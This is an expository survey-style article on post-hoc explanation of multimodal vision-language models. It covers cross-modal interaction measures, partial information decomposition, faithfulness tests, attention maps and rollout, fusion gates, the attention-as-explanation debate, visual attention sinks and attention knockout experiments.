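# Post-hoc explanation of multimodal models: what attention weights, gradients and surrogate models reveal about cross-modal interactions

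## What a cross-modal interaction is and how an explanation can be checked

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that takes in two or more kinds of data, called modalities, and produces one output from them. The most common pair is an image and a text, such as a photograph and a question about it, but models also take in sound, video and tables of measurements. Most of these systems are large neural networks, and a person can't tell from their learned parameters how the image and the text each contributed to an answer. Post-hoc explanation is the attempt to work this out after training, without changing the model. Some methods examine weights inside the network, some take derivatives of its output, and others fit a simpler model that imitates the network and examine that simpler model instead.

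Explaining a model that takes two modalities means asking whether it combined them, as well as the usual question of which parts of the input mattered. High accuracy doesn't prove that the model combined them. In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) recall an early benchmark for visual question answering (answering a written question about an image) on which a later method scored highly while ignoring the image. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) survey many such cases, which they call modality collapse, in *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?*

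Some tasks can't be done this way. *GeoPID* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text that praises a spotless bedroom, next to a picture of a bedroom with clothes all over it. The speaker is being sarcastic, but the text alone reads as praise and the picture alone just shows a messy room. To detect the sarcasm, a model has to use the mismatch between the text and the picture.

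### Where the modalities meet in a network

Nearly all current multimodal models are built on the transformer, a network that represents its input as a sequence of vectors called tokens, each of which may stand for a piece of a word or a patch of an image. In each layer, an operation called attention compares a "query" vector from each token with a "key" vector from every token, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the tokens' "value" vectors. This step moves information between tokens, so it can mix information from text and images.

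The simplest design, used by VisualBERT and UNITER, puts text and image tokens in one sequence and runs a single transformer over it. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) divides the table of attention scores in such a model into four blocks: text to text, text to image, image to text and image to image. Information passes between the modalities through the two mixed blocks.

*ViLBERT* (Lu, Batra and colleagues, 2019) instead keeps two streams, one for text and one for image regions, and joins them at certain layers by co-attention. Each stream computes its own queries, keys and values, then passes its keys and values to the other stream, so that each stream's queries attend to the other modality. Such a layer uses only the two mixed blocks of the score table, so *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* treats two-stream attention as a restricted version of one-stream attention, though this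 is exact only if the streams share their attention parameters. The two families performed equally well in that paper's controlled experiments.

A dual encoder, such as CLIP, combines the modalities only at the last step. One network turns the image into a vector, another turns the text into a vector, and the output is a similarity score between the two. So the model has no attention weights between words and image patches to inspect.

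The fourth design starts from a language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, in which CLIP's image encoder produces features Z, a learned matrix W maps them to H = WZ, and the vectors H enter the language model as if they were word embeddings. All mixing of image and text then happens inside the language model. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) finds that projecting a vision encoder's features into a language model is still the dominant arrangement for models that read images, though some newer systems process all modalities as one token stream without a separate encoder.

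The labels "early fusion" and "late fusion" are best avoided here because authors use them in incompatible ways. An and colleagues treat LLaVA as a late-fusion model, but it fits the definition of early fusion in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026).

### Additive and interactive functions

Write f(t, v) for the model's score on text t and image v. Hessel and Lee call the model multimodally additive if there are two functions, one of the text and one of the image, such that

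f(t, v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v).

A model is additive if its score is a function of the image plus a function of the text, so each image contributes a fixed amount whatever text accompanies it. A linear model over joined text and image features is additive, and so is any ensemble that sums the scores of a text classifier and an image classifier. If a model's score can't be written as such a sum, the model is interactive, and the part of its output that can't be written this way is the cross-modal interaction. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) uses the same idea for features in general. Its example is ReLU(x1 + x2), which returns the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. Although it contains a sum, this function can't be written as a function of x1 plus a function of x2.

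These definitions concern what the trained function computes, which a model's architecture does not reliably show. A transformer with full cross-attention can learn an additive function if simple patterns in the training data suffice. A dual encoder, which Sim and colleagues describe as having no cross-modal fusion, usually has an interaction in its output because the similarity score multiplies text features by image features. Hessel and Lee built a synthetic task on this kind of product. They drew pairs of random vectors, labelled each pair by whether the dot product was positive or negative, and projected the two vectors into spaces of 2,000 and 1,000 dimensions to simulate two modalities. A linear model reached 52.8% accuracy, barely above guessing, while a feed-forward neural network reached 99.0%.

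### The second difference

To measure an interaction on one example, choose a reference input for each modality, that is, a blank or masked input that stands for its absence. Call these t0 and v0, and run the model four times. The second difference is

D = f(t, v) − f(t, v0) − f(t0, v) + f(t0, v0).

Suppose the model gives the correct answer a score of 0.1 with neither input, 0.3 with only the image, 0.4 with only the text and 0.9 with both. Then D = 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.1 = +0.3. The image adds 0.2 when the text is absent and 0.5 when the text is present, and the interaction D is the difference between these two gains. A positive interaction is usually called synergy.

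If the scores are instead 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, either input is enough by itself and adding the second does not change the score, so D = 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8. This redundancy is a strong interaction in the mathematical sense, even though the model does not need both inputs.

If f is additive, every term in D appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so D is zero for any choice of inputs. Conversely, if D is zero for all texts and images against a fixed reference, then f(t, v) = f(t, v0) + f(t0, v) − f(t0, v0), which is additive. A zero on one example shows only that the four outputs tested are consistent with an additive function. Even for a dual encoder that scores with a plain dot product g(t)·h(v), D depends on what the analyst used as a blank image v0, because D = (g(t) − g(t0))·(h(v) − h(v0)).

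The same formula works for smaller pieces, such as one word and one image patch, but the rest of the input must be held fixed. Tsang and colleagues call this the context and illustrate its importance with the phrase "not very bad", where the effect of "very bad" depends on whether "not" is present. Averaging over every possible context is exact but quickly requires too much computation; the Shapley interaction index is one weighted average of this kind. Tsang and colleagues also note that, for small changes in the inputs, the second difference divided by the product of the two changes approximates the mixed partial derivative ∂²f/∂x1∂x2. This approximation connects methods that mask inputs with methods that take second-order gradients.

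The standard example of a pure interaction is XOR, the function of two bits that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If we fix either bit and average over the other, the output is 1/2 whichever value we fixed. Neither bit has an average effect, so a method that scores each input separately by its average effect gives both a score of zero. But the second difference is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

D is negative for XOR because 0 is treated as "absent", not because the bits are redundant in any ordinary sense. If 1 counts as the absent value for one of the two bits, D becomes +2, and the same sign reversal happens for every function of two bits. With an image and a mask, the absent state is usually clear, so the sign is informative. For features with no natural blank, only the size of D is safe to interpret.

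### The same outputs on another scale

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, the logit, and then converts the logits to probabilities. This conversion does not preserve additivity. For example, a two-class model might have a logit of −4 with neither input, −2 with the image alone, −2 with the text alone and 0 with both. The second difference is 0 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, so the logits are exactly additive. The matching probabilities are about 0.018, 0.119, 0.119 and 0.5, and their second difference is about 0.28. This difference comes entirely from the S-shaped curve that maps logits to probabilities, which is steeper in the middle than at the ends, and not from the network combining the two inputs.

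The sign can change too. Probabilities of 0.01, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 have a second difference of +0.31, but the second difference of their logits is about −0.20, so the same four outputs are synergistic on the probability scale and redundant on the logit scale.

Statisticians have long dealt with interactions that appear on one scale but not on another. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction* (2023) analyses a well-known medical dataset in which a model of the probability detects an interaction, but a model of its logarithm and a logistic model do not. Gotthardt and Steglich (2026), in *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model*, make the same point for models of social networks, where a second difference in probability can be nonzero purely because of the logit mapping. In data on friendships among pupils, they found that returning a friendship and befriending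 friends of friends reinforce each other when pupils form ties but partly substitute for each other when pupils keep them, a contrast that the model's coefficients don't reveal.

The right scale depends on the question. Logits seem the better default for testing whether the network combines its inputs, since otherwise any ensemble of a text model and an image model would count as interactive. Probabilities are the better scale for studying the answer a user sees. When a model has many classes, adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a joint effect of image and text that is equal across classes appears as an interaction in every logit without affecting the output. Measuring the interaction in the difference between two classes' logits avoids this problem.

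Papers on explanation differ in which model output they use to define an interaction. Tsang and colleagues assume a logit, as do Hessel and Lee, while *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* (Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2026) uses a confidence between 0 and 1. Interaction scores based on logits are therefore not directly comparable with those based on confidences.

### Interactions in a model, information in data

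"Synergy" and "redundancy" have a second meaning, in information theory, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. Partial information decomposition (PID) starts from a joint distribution of two sources, X1 and X2, and a target Y. It splits the information that the sources jointly carry about the target, measured in bits, into four non-negative parts:

I(X1, X2; Y) = R + U1 + U2 + S.

R is redundant information, which is available from either source. U1 and U2 are the information unique to the first and second source, and S is synergistic information, which only the two together supply. *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) illustrates the terms with a photograph of a noodle dish. A caption that names the dish is redundant with the picture. If the question is whether the item is edible, the relevant information is unique to the image. If the question is what the dish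 is called and whether it is common in Singapore, the answer depends on the image and the question together, so the information is synergistic.

*Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) computes the parts using a definition it adopts, which compares the real data with every distribution that keeps each source's separate relation to the target but lets the pairing between sources vary. Synergy is the information the sources jointly carry about the target in the real data, minus the smallest amount they carry in any of these distributions. If the target is the XOR of two fair, independent bits, neither bit alone carries information about it, so one of these distributions has zero joint information and the whole 1 bit is synergy. The older measure of three-way information equals redundancy minus synergy (R − S), so it can be zero even when both are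 large.

Liang and colleagues report the exact decomposition for three logical functions of two random bits. Set beside the second differences, with 0 as the absent value, it shows how far apart the two notions are:

| Function | Outputs (neither, first, second, both) | Second difference | Redundant bits | Synergistic bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | +1 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.5 |
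| XOR | 0, 1, 1, 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The second differences of AND and OR have opposite signs, but their partial information decompositions (PIDs) are identical, because swapping 0 and 1 throughout turns OR into AND and information doesn't depend on how values are named. XOR has the most negative second difference but no redundancy. A second difference therefore can't be read as a PID component, even though papers use "synergy" and "redundancy" for both.

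PID can also describe a model if Y is the model's prediction instead of the true label. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, did this for 26 models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. They obtained the text-only prediction by replacing the image's embeddings with random noise of matching mean and spread, and the image-only prediction by doing the same to the text's embeddings. Synergy was high on MMBench (general visual reasoning) and POPE (which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image). It was noticeably lower on Reefknot and the medical benchmark PMC-VQA, where information unique to the text played a larger part. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) found a similar division between benchmarks with 20 models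 and six benchmarks, with text-unique shares above 60% on Reefknot, PMC-VQA and MMMU.

The same models thus have different profiles on different questions, so a PID share describes a model on a given dataset, averaged over its examples. But a person who wants an explanation usually wants one for a particular answer. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (2025) calls measuring interactions for single examples an open issue and proposes an estimator for it.

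Correlation between modalities is different from interaction. Pictures of beaches tend to come with captions about beaches, whether or not any model exists. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (Liang, 2024) treats connections between modalities and interactions between them as separate principles. The bits in the XOR example are independent but interact completely. If the second bit instead always copies the first and the model outputs their average, the bits are perfectly correlated and their information about the output is entirely redundant (1 bit), but the second difference is zero.

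Correlation makes interactions harder to find. If the second bit always copies the first, the product of the bits and their average agree on every example in the data, though only the product is interactive. To tell them apart, we have to run the model on pairs of bits that never occur in the data. *Feature Interaction Interpretability* (2020) recommends sampling features independently for this reason, and Hessel and Lee evaluate their models on mismatched images and texts when they compute the nearest additive model. But the model's behaviour on a beach photograph with a caption about tax law may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary inputs.

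### Checking an explanation

A local explanation, such as a heat map over one photograph, concerns one input, while a global explanation concerns a model's behaviour across a dataset, such as how much accuracy the model loses if one removes all its interactions. Global figures can hide interactions in individual examples. If half the examples have a second difference of +0.3 and half have −0.3, the mean is zero.

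Explanations are usually judged by their faithfulness, which is how well they match what the model computes. Plausibility is how well they match what a person expects to see. Ky and colleagues warn that people may deploy poorly grounded models because of convincing but false explanations. For example, if a model answers "yes" to "Is there a tennis racket?" because questions of that form usually have the answer yes, a heat map that highlights the racket would be plausible but unfaithful. A map that highlights nothing might be faithful, even though it would look broken.

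Researchers commonly test faithfulness with deletion and insertion curves. An explanation ranks the image patches by importance. For the deletion curve, one masks the patches from the most important down and records the model's confidence after each step, with the text left intact. The score is the area under this curve, and lower is better, since removing what matters should hurt quickly. The insertion curve starts from a fully masked image and reveals patches in the same order, and there a larger area is better. If I_k is the top-ranked fraction k of the image I, T is the text, and I_∅ is the masked image, Ky and colleagues write the two areas as

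deletion = ∫ f(I \ I_k, T) dk and insertion = ∫ f(I_∅ ∪ I_k, T) dk, for k from 0 to 1.

Take an image of four patches. If confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 as the patches go, the area by the trapezoid rule is about 0.28. Suppose the opposite ranking gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. Its area is about 0.73, so the first ranking wins clearly. (With the same mask in both tests, the insertion area of a ranking equals the deletion area of its reverse. The two tests are still not duplicates, because each looks at different partly masked images.)

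These curves cannot separate an interaction from a modality's own effect. Deleting the whole image while keeping the text lowers the output by f(t, v) − f(t, v0), which is the image's own effect plus the interaction. In the first numerical example this sum is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. In the redundant example it is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the curve can stay flat however good the ranking is. Ky and colleagues work out the extreme case, a model that is fully confident given either modality alone. A perfect explanation of the image then gets a deletion area of 1, the worst possible, while a random ranking gets an insertion area of 1, the best possible.

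The pointing game tests plausibility. It needs images in which people have drawn a box or outline around the relevant object. A heat map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside the marked region (some versions allow a small margin), and the final score is the share of hits. The test is easy to run and understand, but it ignores everything in the map except the peak. Large objects also inflate the score, because a random point has a 40% chance of landing in a box that covers 40% of the picture. And because the test never removes anything from the input, it can't distinguish a model that used the racket from one whose heat map merely peaks on it.

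### What access each family of methods needs

The choice of method often comes down to what the analyst can get at.

| Family | What the analyst must have |
|---|---|
| Attention weights and learned fusion weights | Internal weights, recorded while the model runs |
| Tracing of relevance through attention layers | Internal weights and, in many versions, gradients |
| First-order and second-order gradient methods | Gradients of the output with respect to inputs or embeddings |
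| Additive projection, local surrogate models and interaction indices | Outputs only, for many altered inputs |

The methods in the first three rows require a copy of the model, or at least an operator willing to expose its internals. Those in the last row don't, but they take more computation because each altered input requires another run. The description "outputs only" slightly understates what they require. They need a logit or probability for every altered input, and a commercial service that returns only the text of an answer doesn't supply one. The analyst can then get a rough probability by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but this takes many more runs.

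## Attention weights and learned fusion weights

Attention weights are a natural starting point for an analyst who can see inside a model. The model already computes them, they set how much of each image patch goes into the vector for each word, and they are easy to draw as a heat map over the picture. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviews 55 papers from 2020 to early 2024 on explaining attention-based models. Of the papers with an explanation algorithm, 34.6% relied on attention, more than on any other method. This figure isn't specific to images and language, because about 31% of the papers feed a model several versions of one source instead of several modalities, and some deal only with text.

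### What a text-to-image weight is

An attention layer computes token i's query q_i, key k_i and value u_i by multiplying the token's current vector x_i by learned matrices. The weight that token i gives to token j, and the output for token i, are

a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m / √d) and o_i = Σ_j a_ij u_j,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The layer then adds o_i to x_i (the residual connection), so the token keeps its old content and gains some from other tokens.

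A text-to-image weight is an attention weight a_ij whose query belongs to a text token and whose key belongs to an image token. Information moves from the image token into the text token, so some authors call the same link "image to text".

The three designs that have such weights differ in which tokens m the softmax runs over. In a co-attention layer it runs over the image alone, so every word's weights on the image sum to one, even for a word like "the". *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) names LXMERT and ViLBERT as early co-attention models. In a single-stream model the softmax runs over words and patches together, so a word can put most of its weight on other words.

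A language model with image tokens also uses one softmax over text and image tokens, but each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The image usually comes before the question, so the question's tokens can attend to the image's tokens but not the reverse. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, define the text-to-image weight in these models as a_ij, where i indexes a text token and j an image token.

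Suppose the exponentials of a word's attention scores for two image patches are 9 and 1. In a co-attention layer, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. In a single-stream model where the exponentials for the text tokens add up to 90, the weights are 0.09 and 0.01. Plotting tools often rescale each heat map to its own maximum, which makes the two maps look identical even though only a tenth of the word's update in the single-stream model comes from the image.

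### From many weights to one map

Each layer has several attention heads, which are parallel copies of the operation with their own matrices. LLaVA-1.5-13b has 40 layers of 40 heads, so a single question produces 1,600 tables of weights. Researchers usually reduce these to a map by choosing a layer and the text tokens of interest, averaging those tokens' weights over the heads, and laying the result over the grid of patches. *Vision-Language Grounding as Bidirectional Concept Correspondence* (2026) does this at layers 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 of Qwen3.5, averaging over the heads and the tokens of a phrase, and compares the result with a hand-marked outline of the object the phrase names.

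Averaging attention weights across heads discards the differences between them. If one head has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two patches and another has 0.1 and 0.9, both patches average 0.5 and neither stands out on the map. Heads do seem to specialise. According to *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Cao and colleagues (2020) identified heads devoted to combining language with vision. The choice of layer matters too. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) drew averaged maps for InternVL2-76B while it described photographs. Attention concentrated on a few positions with no evident meaning in early and late layers, and spread over several regions of the picture in middle layers. A paper that shows one map should therefore state which layer it comes from and how the heads were combined. Kibria and colleagues note several papers that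 omit these details.

A map from one layer also ignores everything below that layer. By the tenth layer, the vector at a patch's position contains material from other patches, so a weight on the position isn't a weight on that piece of the picture. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tries to trace the weights back to the input:

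1. In each layer l, average the table of weights over the heads to get A_l.
2. Mix in the identity matrix to account for the residual connection: B_l = ½A_l + ½I.
3. Multiply the tables together, from the top layer L down to the first: R = B_L ··· B_2 B_1.
4. Take the row of R that belongs to the word of interest. Its entries for the patches are the map.

In an example with one word, two patches and two layers, the word's first-layer weights on itself, patch 1 and patch 2 are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Patch 1's first-layer weights, in the same order, are 0, 0.4 and 0.6, and the word's second-layer weights are 0.2, 0.8 and 0. Step 2 changes these rows to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0, 0.7, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4, 0). The word's row of R is then 0.6 × (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) + 0.4 × (0, 0.7, 0.3) = (0.36, 0.46, 0.18). Patch 2 receives 0.18, although the word's second-layer weight on it is 0. Of this, 0.06 comes from the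 word's own first-layer weight on patch 2 and 0.12 comes through patch 1.

Rollout treats every weight as an amount of information passed on. It leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward parts of the network, and it sets the residual share at one half whatever the real sizes of the two vectors. All its entries are zero or positive, so it can't represent a patch that counts against an answer. It also gives the same map for every answer: if the model is torn between "cat" and "dog", there is one picture for both. (Later methods multiply the weights by the gradient of one answer's score to get round this.)

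### Two patches

An attention weight can be large even when a layer computes no interaction between text and image. Suppose a layer has one word and two image patches, A and B, whose value vectors are the single numbers +1 and −1. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 regardless of the text, the layer adds 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the word's own vector. The output is additive, a function of the text plus a function of the image, even though the heat map shows most of the word's attention on patch A.

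Now let the weights depend on the text. For a question about the cat they are 0.9 and 0.1, and for a question about the dog they are 0.1 and 0.9. Add a second image in which the two values have changed places. The layer's contributions from the image are then:

| | Image 1 (A = +1, B = −1) | Image 2 (A = −1, B = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the cat | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Question about the dog | −0.8 | 0.8 |

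With the dog question and image 2 as reference inputs, the second difference is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 3.2. If the weights had stayed at 0.9 and 0.1, both rows would be 0.8 and −0.8, and the second difference would be zero. The interaction in this layer comes from the weights changing with the text. A map for one question can't show that change, so the analyst needs at least a second question about the same image.

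Attention weights can change without changing the output. Suppose two patches on opposite sides of a picture both have the value 5. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5, and swapping them gives 5 again, even though the heat map now highlights the other side of the picture. Nearly the same thing happens in practice with two patches of blue sky, because their value vectors are similar.

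Multiplying each weight by the length of the vector it scales partly corrects the problem. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, less than the 0.2 from a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2. The ALTI method, described by Kibria and colleagues, also chains layers together as rollout does, but measures each token's contribution by a distance between vectors. Both corrections account for the value vectors, but neither shows what the weights would have been for another text.

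The example also covers only one layer. In a deep model, later layers apply nonlinear functions to the sum of text and image content, so the two modalities can interact even if every text-to-image weight is constant.

### Gates, routing coefficients and graph weights

Some smaller models have fusion weights that their designers meant people to read. The gated multimodal unit, from a 2017 paper by Arevalo and colleagues, predicts a film's genre from its poster and plot summary. From image features h_V and text features h_T it computes

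h = z ⊙ h_V + (1 − z) ⊙ h_T,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and z is a vector of gates between 0 and 1 that a small layer computes from both inputs. It is tempting to say that a gate of 0.7 means the model relied 70% on the poster. But if h_V is close to zero, a large gate on it adds almost nothing. And a gate that always equals 0.7 makes h exactly additive. If instead the gate varies with the poster alone, the term (1 − z) ⊙ h_T multiplies a function of the image by a function of the text, so there is an interaction even though the gate ignores the text.

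The model in *Multimodal Routing* (Tsai, Ma and colleagues, 2020) recognises sentiment and emotion from speech, using words, sound and video. It builds seven features: one for each modality, one for each pair and one for all three. Each output label j has a "concept" vector c_j. The model starts with equal routing coefficients r_ij from each feature i to each label. It then transforms each feature with a learned matrix, multiplies the result by r_ij and by an activation p_i between 0 and 1, and sums over the features to get c_j. Next it raises r_ij for labels whose concept vector agrees with the transformed feature, lowers it for the others, and repeats the cycle a few times. Each label's score is a linear function of its concept vector, so p_i r_ij is the weight of feature i in the score for label j. Researchers can inspect this weight for one example or average it over a dataset.

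Giving each pair of modalities its own feature does not guarantee that the model separates interactions from single-modality effects. The network that produces the text-and-sound feature can learn a function of the text plus a function of the sound, or ignore one of them, so that feature can have a large coefficient without any interaction. Interactions can also enter through the part of the model labelled "text only". The coefficient on the text feature depends on how well that feature agrees with a concept vector to which every feature contributes, so sound can change the effect of the text.

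The dynamic fusion graph in *Multimodal Language Analysis in the Wild* (Zadeh, Liang and colleagues, 2018) has the same ambiguity. Each node represents a single modality or a combination of modalities, and edges run from each node to the larger combinations that contain it and to the output. For each input, a small network computes a weight between 0 and 1 for every edge, and this weight scales the vector passed along the edge. An analyst can track how these weights change over a sentence, but they do not measure the size of the vectors they scale or show whether the receiving node combines its inputs nonlinearly.

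An advantage of these models is that they have few weights, so it is practical to hold the video fixed, change the words and see which weights change. This is the comparison needed in the two-patch example.

### Interactions from feed-forward weights

The connection weights of a feed-forward network, which are fixed after training, can give more direct evidence of interaction than gates and attention weights, which change with every input. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2018) starts from the observation that two features can interact only if some hidden unit receives both, because a nonlinear function has to act on the two together.

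Their method looks at the first hidden layer. For each unit h, it takes the smaller of the absolute weights from features 1 and 2, and multiplies this by z_h, the unit's greatest possible influence on the output, which it gets by multiplying together the absolute weights of all later layers. The score for the pair is the sum over units:

S(1, 2) = Σ_h z_h · min(|w_h1|, |w_h2|).

If a unit has a weight of 2 on an image feature and 0.5 on a text feature, and an influence of 3, it contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A unit with weights of 4 and 0 contributes nothing, however influential it is. The score requires no gradients or altered inputs, and it describes the whole network rather than one example. A penalty on large weights during training shrinks unnecessary connections towards zero.

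A high score shows only that an interaction is possible. The function ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2) has two hidden units that each receive both features, and the pair's score is 2. Yet the function is additive, because it equals x1 + x2 for all inputs. A unit can also stay on the linear part of its curve. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2 + 10) is additive for all inputs between 0 and 1, but its score is 1.

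The opposite failure, missing a real interaction, matters more for multimodal models. If separate encoders process the image and the text, no unit in the first layer receives both, so every cross-modal score is zero even when the model fuses the two later. The analyst has to start at the layer where the modalities are combined and score pairs of encoder features, which may have no obvious meaning. The calculation doesn't work for attention layers, because their weights change with the input.

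### The dispute over attention as explanation

Doubts about attention maps predate large vision-language models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer on text tasks such as sentiment classification and question answering. They first compared the ranking of words by attention weight with the rankings by gradient and by the effect of leaving each word out, and in most cases found only weak agreement. Then they shuffled the weights at random, which often changed the prediction very little. Finally, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged, and they usually found some. In a scathing film review, the weight moved from "waste" to words with no sentiment, and the predicted sentiment stayed the same. They argued that if two incompatible heat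 maps go with the same prediction, neither can be called the explanation.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) argued that the search had treated the weights as numbers that could be set freely for each example, when the model computes them with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. As a fairer test, they trained a whole second model to give similar predictions with different attention. When a simple network had to do the task using fixed attention weights from one of the two models, the second model's weights were less useful than the original's. They also replaced the learned weights with equal ones and retrained. Accuracy hardly fell on several of the datasets, so attention contributed little there and those datasets could not test whether it explains predictions.

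They also pointed out that an explanation can be useful without being the only one possible. Much of the disagreement arises because people want different things from an explanation. Someone who wants a plausible account of a prediction can accept that there are others, but someone who wants to know what the model used can't. The experiments fit the two-patch example fairly well. In a recurrent network, each word's vector already contains information about its neighbours, so the value vectors resemble each other and moving weight between them has little effect on the output.

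The multimodal literature hasn't settled whether attention is a valid explanation, and Kibria and colleagues call the question contested. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) cite both 2019 papers and add that a fall in attention to the image doesn't imply that cutting that attention would reduce accuracy by less. They and others have turned to experiments that change the weights inside a running model.

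### Visual attention sinks

Kang and colleagues noticed that LLaVA-1.5-7B puts high weight on certain image tokens that are unrelated to the word being processed. These tokens are in the same positions whether the word is "knife" or "cup". Language models similarly put a lot of weight on the start-of-sequence token or on punctuation, and researchers call such tokens attention sinks.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model, hidden dimensions 1415 and 2533 take extreme values at the opening marker, which is an attention sink, and also at the irrelevant image tokens. A token counts as a sink if the larger of the two absolute values is at least 20 times the root mean square of the token's whole vector. The sinks appear in the second layer and persist to the last.

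Blocking attention from text tokens to the sinks barely changed the model's performance on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in the picture. Blocking attention to the same number of randomly chosen image tokens lowered performance markedly. The contributions a_ij u_j from the sinks were also much smaller than those from other image tokens, despite the sinks' high weights. The sinks therefore show both failures from the two-patch example, since their weights hardly respond to the text and their value vectors are close to zero.

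The comparison with random tokens is imperfect because the random condition disturbed many more parts of the image in total. It used new random tokens at every layer, whereas the sinks stay largely the same. The paper acknowledges this, and also that forcing weights to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. On the Pascal VOC photographs, 90.5% of sinks lie in the background, but so do 82.9% of all image tokens, so sinks are only somewhat more likely to be there than image tokens overall.

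A further experiment moved 60% of the weight on sinks, in text as well as image, to the other image tokens. Doing this only in heads that already concentrated on relevant parts of the image raised accuracy on POPE from 84.8% to 85.9%. Doing it in every head left the model unable to produce a response, and it scored zero. Sinks may therefore serve a purpose. The weights in a softmax must sum to one, so a head with nothing to add must still put its weight somewhere, and a sink may be a harmless place for it. Sinks are best removed before reading a heat map, since otherwise the brightest patches may be the ones that matter least.

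### Blocking attention between image and text

Attention knockout, which Geva and colleagues (2023) developed for text-only language models, blocks one token from attending to another and measures how the model's answer changes. The experimenter adds minus infinity to the attention score between the two tokens before the softmax, which makes the weight exactly zero. The remaining weights increase so that they still sum to one. If the weights were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking the first would change the others to 0.75 and 0.25. Information that reached the attending token in earlier layers is not removed.

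In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) traced how four LLaVA models answer questions about photographs by blocking attention links in a window of nine layers at a time. They took six types of question from the GQA dataset, with an average of about 920 examples each, and kept those the model answered correctly. They measured the relative change in the probability of the answer, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.32 counts as −60%.

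In LLaVA-1.5-13b, stopping the question's tokens from attending to the image lowered the answer's probability by about 60% on average in layers 0 to 4. A second drop near layer 10 was about 21% for four of the six question types and smaller for the other two. Blocking attention to the image from the last position, where the model produces its answer, had little effect for most question types. Blocking attention from that position to the question lowered the probability by up to about 30% for one type, mostly in the middle layers. Image information therefore reaches the answer mainly through the question's tokens, and a heat map of attention from the last position would miss most of this.

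Zhang and colleagues then separated the patches containing objects named in the question from the other patches. The other patches accounted for most of the early drop, and the named objects for most of the later one. This distinction matters because a knockout, like a deletion curve, measures the image's own effect and the interaction together. The early transfer could be a general summary of the scene that the model would make for any question. In the later transfer, the patches that matter depend on the question, and this kind of text-dependent weighting produces an interaction.

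Kaduri and colleagues found a similar route in a larger model, InternVL2-76B, which they asked to describe 80 photographs. The prompt made up less than 5% of the tokens but received over 60% of the attention from the words being generated. They blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens and had a language model compare the objects in the new description with those in the original, using the F1 score, which is 1 when the two lists match and 0 when they share nothing. (Because the matching is imprecise, even harmless changes score only about 0.8.) When the generated words couldn't attend to the image, F1 was 0.4, so the model could still name many of the main objects from what the prompt's tokens had stored. When the prompt's tokens couldn't attend to the image, F1 was zero, even though the generated words still had full access to it. The attention to the prompt was therefore largely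 an indirect way of using the image, but someone reading only the weights might conclude that the model was neglecting the image.

The layers that matter most vary between model families. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that blocking attention to an object's tokens hurts LLaVA models most in early to middle layers, and InternVL in middle to later ones. Attention among text tokens also matters. In *Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), blocking it in middle layers, such as layers 13 to 20 of LLaVA-OneVision, made the model more likely to draw on the wrong part of its visual input. The wording of a question thus affects how the model uses an image through text-to-text weights, which text-to-image maps do not show.

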